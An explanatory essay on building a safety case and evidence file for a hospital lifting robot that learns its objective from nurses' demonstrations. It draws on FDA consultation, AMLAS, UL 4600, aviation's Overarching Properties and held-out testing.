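Monitoring the lifting robot would detect some faults only after they had hurt people. Suppose 50 hospitals each do 20 lifts a day, and an update raises the drop rate from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. Over 20 days, the hospitals would expect ten drops instead of two. An alarm set to go off at the sixth drop would have about a 93% chance of catching the fault within those 20 days, and less than a 2% chance of a false alarm if the drop rate hadn't changed. But six patients would have fallen by the time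 it went off. If only one hospital had the update, it would take 1,000 days to do the same number of lifts, so there is a strong reason to test local updates more thoroughly before installing them.

Monitoring also has to cover changes the maker did not start. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asked how makers should detect updates to models they obtain from other companies. If the lifting robot depended on such a model, an update could change how the robot lifts even though no nurse had recorded a new demonstration. The maker could prevent this by keeping its own fixed copy of the model and treating any replacement as a new version.

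The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objected to tests of general "competency" and asked for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. That would suit the lifting robot, since a robot that moves objects well may still choose the wrong lift for a frail patient. The Chamber also warned that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage makers to design with the boundaries in mind rather than the risks.

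Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation. Covington notes that the FDA took years to turn its 2019 paper on changing AI devices into guidance, so makers may wait some time for firm rules.

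Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is mostly true of the lifting robot, but the hospital knows more about its own demonstrations. If the ten new recordings came from a short-staffed shift, the maker may have no way to find out unless the hospital tells it. A plan that relies on hospitals' recordings should therefore make each hospital responsible for reporting who gave the demonstrations and under what conditions, and leave the maker responsible for deciding whether to use them.

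## What should the evidence file for a learned objective contain?

Knowing who gave the demonstrations helps a certifier only if the maker can say which claim about the robot that information supports. Makers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants set out such links between evidence and claims in a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) define a safety case in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

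### Claims, arguments and evidence

The maker starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones, until a test, a calculation or a document can support each of them directly. For the protective stop described earlier, part of the case might look like this:

- Broad claim: the arm cannot crush a patient against the bed rail.
- Narrower claim: the arm stops within a fifth of a second if it presses with more than 100 newtons. Evidence: tests with a force gauge.
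- Narrower claim: the stop fails dangerously less than 0.1 times per million hours. Evidence: a calculation from component data.
- Assumption: a push of 100 newtons or less does not injure the patient.

The argument explains why the narrower claims and the assumption are enough to support the broad claim. Many makers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). A physiotherapist who saw the assumption written down could object that 100 newtons would injure a frail patient. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, because it undermines the claim even if all the test results are correct.

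### What AMLAS asks of the data

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps makers build a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, the component that recognises objects for a car must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames.
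2. Translate them into measurable requirements for the model. In the same example, the model must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how accurately it finds and locates signs.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Have a separate team verify it, using data the developers have never seen.
6. Install it and test the whole system.

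Each AMLAS stage ends with a template argument for the maker to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence in all. The third stage requires data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

| Property | What demonstrations can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data match the place of use | The beds and rooms are like those where the robot will work | Whether a movement that suits a nurse's body suits the robot's |
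| Completeness: the data cover the range of conditions | Which kinds of patient and bed appear | What nurses would do in conditions that do not appear |
| Accuracy: the data match the truth | Whether the sensors measured force correctly | Whether the nurse chose the right lift |
| Balance: each important kind of case appears often enough | How many lifts involved a close choice between force and time | Which kinds of case are important |

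Completeness is hard to achieve even with plenty of data. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Large datasets can also lack balance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from male patients.

AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to machines that learn by trial and error. These machines generate their own data, so the maker writes plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of assembling three datasets. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe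 zones. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time and averaged 15.9 steps in those zones. The verification team also ran 250 trials that began close to an obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% in these trials and the average rose to 23.5 steps, so the researchers advised returning to an earlier stage.

Engineers wrote that vehicle's reward by hand. Neither version of AMLAS has a step for a reward that the machine infers from demonstrations. AMLAS expects engineers to write safety requirements first and then decide what data they need, but with a learned objective, the demonstrations come first and determine how the robot judges its lifts. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers often treat requirements as implicit in the data, and warn that this leaves rare events such as accidents poorly specified. The lifting robot's maker would therefore need some written requirements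 from elsewhere, such as force limits from injury research, before recording any nurses.

### UL 4600 and the Overarching Properties

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product and includes long lists of prompts, or matters the case should address. One prompt covers inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training data. Records of the demonstrations could help a maker answer that prompt, but not identify which other hazards of lifting belong on the list.

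The lists would not help much with those hazards either. UL based the prompts in the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), on light road vehicles and made no specific attempt to cover other uses. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard covers products that work without human supervision, so it might not apply to a robot that a nurse supervises. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the standard also describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

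Aviation's Overarching Properties deal more directly with learned objectives. They grew out of a 2015 workshop held by the US Federal Aviation Administration, and aim to be a short list of properties that would justify approving any product for use on an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three properties:

- Intent: the record of what the product should do correctly and completely captures what its stakeholders want.
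- Correctness: the product does what that record describes, under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

The hurried robot could have Correctness if the record consisted of its learned weights, but it would not have Intent.

The evidence file needs more than recordings of the demonstrations. Holloway defines desired behaviour as the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, and these must include whatever regulators and the safety assessment require. Recordings show only what some nurses did. They also leave out most of the situations the robot will meet, so a maker who relied on them alone would have to show that nearly everything the robot does with an unusual patient is harmless.

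The properties also depend on the assumption that stakeholders "have the knowledge to express the desired behavior". Makers have to state this assumption but not justify it, even though engineers often use demonstrations because experts cannot express the desired behavior. Holloway says the assumption could become a requirement if experience contradicted it, and learned objectives seem a good reason to make that change.

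*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties are too abstract to be a complete certification method. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a NASA paper, calls it a misconception that they are too abstract to be practical. The two positions are compatible, since the white paper also says that users can refine the properties for machine learning. Refining them for a learned objective means deciding what evidence would show Intent.

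### Why training demonstrations cannot also be the test

Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. A robot will usually match the demonstrations that trained it even if it learned the wrong objective, so matching them is weak evidence that the objective is right. Suppose nurses chose between two lifts by tossing a coin. A robot that memorised 20 of their choices would match all 20 but predict new choices correctly only half the time. An inferred w can also match every recorded choice and still be wrong, as in the earlier example of the heavier patient.

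The usual solution is to hold some demonstrations back, but with only 20, this substantially reduces the data left to learn from. Suppose each demonstration is a choice between two lifts, and the w at which those lifts tie is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The nurses' true w is 4, and they always choose the better lift.

| Held back | Used for training | Average width of the range left for w | Highest disagreement rate still plausible if the robot matches every held-back choice |
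|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.95 | No independent evidence |
| 5 | 15 | 1.25 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.81 | 26% |
| 15 | 5 | 3.25 | 18% |

The last column uses the zero-failure formula with 95% confidence. Holding back ten choices nearly doubles the uncertainty about w, and a robot with a perfect score on them could still disagree with nurses a quarter of the time. With five held back, a robot that disagrees 20% of the time has a 33% chance of a perfect score.

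Trinh and colleagues compared their regret bound with other stopping rules, including one that held back demonstrations at regular intervals and stopped asking for more once the robot's policy matched all the held-back ones. When people taught the simulated agent, this rule needed demonstrations in 64% of situations in the grid world and 60% in the driving task, more than twice the share that the regret bound needed. The robot learns nothing from the held-back demonstrations, and the rule also rejects good policies that differ slightly from the teacher's. The bound needs fewer demonstrations because it relies on a model of the teacher, so it cannot replace a test of whether that model is right.

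Developers could also train 20 versions of the robot, each with a different demonstration left out, and test each version on the demonstration it didn't see. This uses all the data and is a sensible internal check. However, the developers see every demonstration, and they are testing the training method rather than the final robot.

It also matters which demonstrations the maker holds back. If four nurses gave five each, holding back one from each nurse would test whether the robot can predict nurses it has already learned from. Holding back all five from one nurse would be a better test, though it would cover only one new person. Demonstrations from the same short-staffed ward would share the same fault however the maker divided them.

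With only 20 demonstrations, the maker should probably train on all of them and let an examiner gather new evidence that is easier to collect. Nurses who did not teach the robot could choose between videos of lifts. If the robot matched their choices in 59 out of 59 independent comparisons, the examiner could conclude with 95% confidence that it disagrees with them less than 5% of the time. The comparisons would have to be ones on which nearly all nurses agree, because otherwise even a good robot would fail.

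### An illustrative file for the lifting robot

The file below is an illustration, not a regulator's template. Its main claim is that the robot can move certain adults from bed to wheelchair at an acceptable risk. The numbers are invented, except those from earlier calculations.

| Item | What the file might contain | Claim it supports | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | Ten nurses, picked at random from trained staff at two hospitals, who each did two lifts on fully staffed shifts | The demonstrations show careful practice | Shift records showing that the nurses were covering for absent colleagues |
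| Patients and rooms | A grid of 36 combinations of weight, mobility, bed and room, with the 20 demonstrations marked on it | The demonstrations cover the conditions of use | An empty square inside those conditions |
| Disagreement | Each nurse's separate answers to the same choices between lifts, with reasons | A w between 3 and 5 covers every reasonable view | Nurses or patients with good reasons for a w outside that range |
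| Modelling assumptions | The feature list, the prior, the model of the nurses and the simulation of the patient | Other reasonable assumptions lead to the same lifts | A reasonable assumption that switches the robot to a different lift |
| Regret bound | At most 10 points under 95% of the plausible objectives | The lifts are nearly as good as possible by the nurses' standards | A missing feature, such as dignity |
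| Independent examination | 59 matching choices by nurses at a third hospital | The robot agrees with people who did not teach it | Developers who saw the questions beforehand |
| Trials | 29,956 mannequin lifts without a drop, then supervised lifts of patients | The robot drops fewer than one patient in 10,000 | Patients who move in ways that mannequins cannot |
| Protective limits | A certified stop at 100 newtons, and a safe way to end each stage of the lift | A bad choice by the robot does limited harm | Injuries from forces below the limit |
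| Conditions of use | Adults of 50 to 100 kilograms without hip or shoulder injuries, powered beds, a nurse present, and no learning in use | The evidence applies to the lifts the robot will do | Wards that routinely ignore the conditions |
| Withdrawal triggers | Any drop, or 18 overruled choices in 200 lifts | The hospital will stop using the robot when the evidence no longer applies | Staff who do not record problems |

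Even if every demonstration fills a different square of the grid, 16 of the 36 squares will be empty. For each empty square, the maker can record more demonstrations or exclude that combination from the conditions of use. Requiring the file to show the grid makes the empty squares harder to ignore.

Nurses should answer separately before they discuss their choices. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced a majority vote of three specialists with a decision the same specialists reached together. Discussion probably helps when there is a correct diagnosis. When nurses differ over how much discomfort is acceptable, the junior nurses may simply defer during discussion, so the file should include both the original answers and any later agreement.

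The file should include assumptions that are easy to overlook. Trinh and colleagues' method assumes that the robot can translate a person's situations and actions into its own. For example, a nurse may slow a lift when they feel the patient's muscles tense. If the robot cannot sense the tension, the recordings will show a change of speed for no apparent reason, and the algorithm may wrongly infer a preference for slow lifts.

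Some items in the file can compensate for weaknesses in others. For example, nurses watching videos might notice a loss of dignity that the regret bound doesn't capture. The examination is much less useful if the examiner replaces the videos with a list of forces and times, because the list doesn't capture that loss either.

Excluding learning in use follows aviation's approach. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by a research group that includes Airbus, Boeing and US government agencies, concluded that the first machine learning systems in commercial aircraft would be ones that stop learning before they enter service.

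The robot could check some of the conditions itself. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose turning the assumptions in a safety case into a model that a machine checks while it works. In one of their examples, a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, and the machine treats it as faulty. The lifting robot could similarly refuse to lift a patient who weighs too much, but it could not detect that the nurses who taught it had been in a hurry.

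The trigger for overruled choices relies on the nurses to detect a bad objective. If they normally overrule 5% of the robot's choices, the chance that they overrule 18 or more in 200 lifts is less than 2%. If the rate doubles, that chance is about 70%. A rise like that could reveal a problem with the objective before anyone is hurt, but the rate might also fall because nurses have stopped paying attention.

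### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main criticism of safety cases is that the maker knows the conclusion before collecting the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking people to show a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

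A learned objective gives makers many ways to do this. As shown earlier, just raising the upper limit on w can cut the regret bound to zero. A maker could also select the gentlest nurses, or try several feature lists and report the best result. One remedy is for the maker to commit to these choices in writing before recording anyone, and to list every analysis in the file, including those that gave worse results.

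Another remedy is to include doubts in the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for "argument defeaters" and describes two workshops on them. Participants included British defence officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany. The last column of the table above serves the same purpose. That column would be more convincing if an examiner wrote it, because a maker might list only the doubts it can answer.

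Imrie and colleagues' vehicle example is careful, but an independent reader can still find several problems in it. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the evidence is an average, so many missions could have exceeded it. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the developers could claim with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least about 57.7%, not the required 60%. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so it would reward collisions. One of the printed formal requirements uses the code for hitting the obstacle instead of the code for reaching the goal, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The formulas are probably misprinted, since the vehicle rarely hit anything, but the same mistakes in a real safety case could lead to the wrong behaviour being approved.

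Independent challenge has limits too. Holloway acknowledges that the standard ways of evaluating arguments take training and experience and are not foolproof. Reviewers paid by the maker may also be reluctant to reject its product. A regulator could reduce this problem by appointing the reviewers itself and charging the maker a fixed fee whatever they decide.

Safety cases have some support in practice. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) cites the computer scientist John Rushby's argument that approaches of this kind have significantly reduced accidents and deaths in the industries that adopted them, though other safety improvements may explain part of the reduction. The main alternative is a fixed list of required steps. Holloway points out that nobody has proved such lists sufficient in aviation either, but they have an impressive record there. Learned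 objectives have no comparable record on which to base a list, so a safety case is probably the better option for now.

Publishing the file would let people with no stake in the sale look for defeaters. The developers of the SMIRK emergency brake published theirs, but there appears to be no public safety case for a robot that inferred its objective from demonstrations.
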